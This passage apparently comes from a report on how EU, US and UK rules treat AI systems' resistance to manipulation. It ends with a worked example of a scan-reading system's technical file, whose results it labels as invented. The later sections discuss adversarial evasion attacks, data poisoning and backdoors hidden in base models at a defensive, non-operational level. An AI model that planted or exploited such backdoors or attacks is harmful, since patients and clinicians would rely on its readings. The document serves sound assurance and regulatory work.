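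Self-assessment is a weak check against manipulation because the provider chooses the attacks, sets the threshold and benefits from a pass. The Act makes it harder to hide bad results. The technical file must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed, and the provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years. A provider that ran 20 tests and showed buyers only the best result would have to leave 19 reports out of the file to hide the others, and an investigator might discover the omission. But nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system goes on sale.

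### The new dates and the missing standards

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III and by a year for products.

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

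Other systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a scan reader in July 2028 could go on selling identical copies for years under medical-device law alone. The rule may discourage repairs, because retraining a network to resist a new attack could count as a significant change and bring in all the duties at once.

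The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Authorities presume that a provider that follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for how to meet Article 15's cybersecurity duty.

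This is a fair reason for some delay, since "appropriate" gives engineers little guidance. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards. The rules could therefore still take effect before the standards are ready. The EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement in a joint opinion in January 2026. Their concern seems justified mainly because the exemption for existing systems means that some systems sold during the extra months will never have to comply.

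In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, found no support among its members for a change that would have largely exempted medical devices and several other products from the high-risk rules. The final law kept medical devices under those rules but moved machinery to separate ones. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements there, so a company that makes AI that reads medical scans can't yet be certain which duties will remain.

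### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates scan-reading software as a medical device. Since 2023, makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In draft guidance from January 2025, which is not legally binding, the FDA named data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats to AI devices.

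Many medical devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are as safe and effective as one already on sale. That comparison is weak evidence that the new device resists manipulation if nobody ever attacked the older one. The FDA can approve certain updates in advance, which could let a maker retrain a model to resist a new attack without applying again.

In 2025 NIST published a taxonomy of attacks that testers can use to describe what they have tried. It separates evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on models that classify or predict, and covers prompt injection for models that generate text. It sorts attackers by their goals, abilities and knowledge, much as a threat model does. Its use is voluntary, and it has no pass mark. A supplier that cites the taxonomy tells the buyer which kinds of attack it considered, but not how thoroughly it tested for them.

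In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to have independent staff challenge each model, check that its reasoning was sound, and compare its predictions with what happened. A deep network can predict accurately even when nobody can fully explain its reasoning. Lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit. With a deep network, those reasons often come from a post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong.

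Since 2024, private Medicare plans have had to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances, and a qualified clinician must review any refusal on medical grounds. In a 2023 model bulletin, the association of state insurance regulators said insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI. These measures mainly protect patients from wrongful treatment by insurers. They do much less to make insurers show that hospitals can't manipulate their software into approving claims. US agencies can replace guidance without a new law, so a company should check which versions apply before it files.

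The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Medical-device law covers AI systems that read scans, the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk cover some banks, and the Department for Work and Pensions' systems fall mainly under data protection and equality law. A British company has to follow the AI Act if it sells a system in the EU, or if customers use the system's output there.

### The file for a scan-reading system

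Suppose a company wants to start selling software in September 2028. The software marks suspected tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to check, and the company built it on a public image model. Because the software informs a diagnosis, EU device law normally requires an outside body to assess it. The table is based on the contents that Annex IV of the AI Act prescribes for the technical file, and its results are invented.

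| Claim | What the company can submit | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The software has a defined purpose | A statement that it assists radiologists and doesn't approve payments | Design |
| It finds most tumours | It found 552 of 600 in scans from three new hospitals | Tests |
| It resists known attacks | Four attacks on each of 500 scans that it had read correctly | Tests |
| It rejects files altered after the scan | A signature check on every file | Design, plus tests of the code |
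| Radiologists catch its mistakes | They caught 41 of 60 planted errors | Tests |
| The company's own training data are sound | Records of origin, and a sample checked against patients' charts | Records and tests |
| The base model's training data were clean | The model's name, version and signature | Cannot be shown |
| The software marks a region for good medical reasons | Heat maps and a description of the network | Cannot be shown |
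| There is no backdoor | Results from several scanners | Cannot be shown |
| No untried attack will work | Nothing | Cannot be shown |
| The company will notice problems in use | Logs, random audits and a reporting plan | Design, until there are results from use |

The accuracy claim is the easiest to support. The software found 552 of 600 tumours, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to 94%. The assessor should mainly ask whether the three hospitals resemble the ones that will buy the software.

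For the attack tests, the company let the attacker see the weights and change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels. At least one of the four attacks changed the answer on 140 of the 500 scans, so worst-case accuracy was 72%, with an interval from about 68% to 76%. The file has to include the limits on the attacker, because the accuracy figure can't be interpreted without them.

The company's firmest claim about manipulation concerns a part of the system that contains no AI. The scanner signs a hash of each image, and the software checks that signature. Unlike test results, this check covers altered images that nobody tested, because it doesn't depend on how the network responds to them. It works only if the scanner's key stays secret, the code is correct and the scanner itself is trustworthy, and an assessor can examine all of these with ordinary security methods.

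Someone who controls the scanner could get past that check. The attack would then work on about 28% of scans, and radiologists missed 32% of the planted errors (19 of 60). If those rates were independent and held during a real attack, about 9% of attempts would lead to a wrong final reading. That assumption is doubtful, because an attacker would choose scans that radiologists also find hard to read. With only 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could also be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

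The claims about the base model and backdoors are weak, as they would be for any model someone else trained, and the law gives the company limited help. A supplier of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and access that the provider needs, but the Osborne Clarke text exempts most free, open-source components. General-purpose models are the main ones it doesn't exempt, and a model trained only on tissue or scan images may not be one. The company could report that its scanners found 18 of 20 backdoors that testers had planted in copies of the model, but it shouldn't claim that the software has no backdoors.

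Annex IV also requires the company to describe the system's "general logic" and the relevance of its different parameters. The company can describe the layers, the training data and the quantity that training reduced. But it can't say what most of the network's millions of weights contribute to a particular mark on a scan, and its heat maps can't show this either. The Act requires information that helps to explain outputs only "where applicable", so this gap needn't block approval, but the assessor has to rely on tests to judge nearly everything the network does.

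For monitoring, the Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A planted fault could go unused for longer, so the company should keep the logs for years if privacy law allows. It should also describe in the first file how it will retrain the model against new attacks. A change planned for in the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so the company could fix a weakness without repeating the whole assessment.

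The software isn't illegal just because four of the claims cannot be shown to be true. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, not to eliminate it. The company should list those four claims openly and state what would limit the harm if each were false. For instance, a radiologist could read every scan before seeing the software's marks, and the software could have no power to remove a scan from the queue. If a backdoor made the software miss a tumour, the radiologist could still find it.

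That argument holds only for the purpose stated in the file. If an insurer later used the same software to approve surgery without a radiologist, there would be no human check behind the 28% success rate, and some of the hospitals that gain from the software's mistakes would control the scanners. The file would then no longer show that the remaining risk was acceptable.
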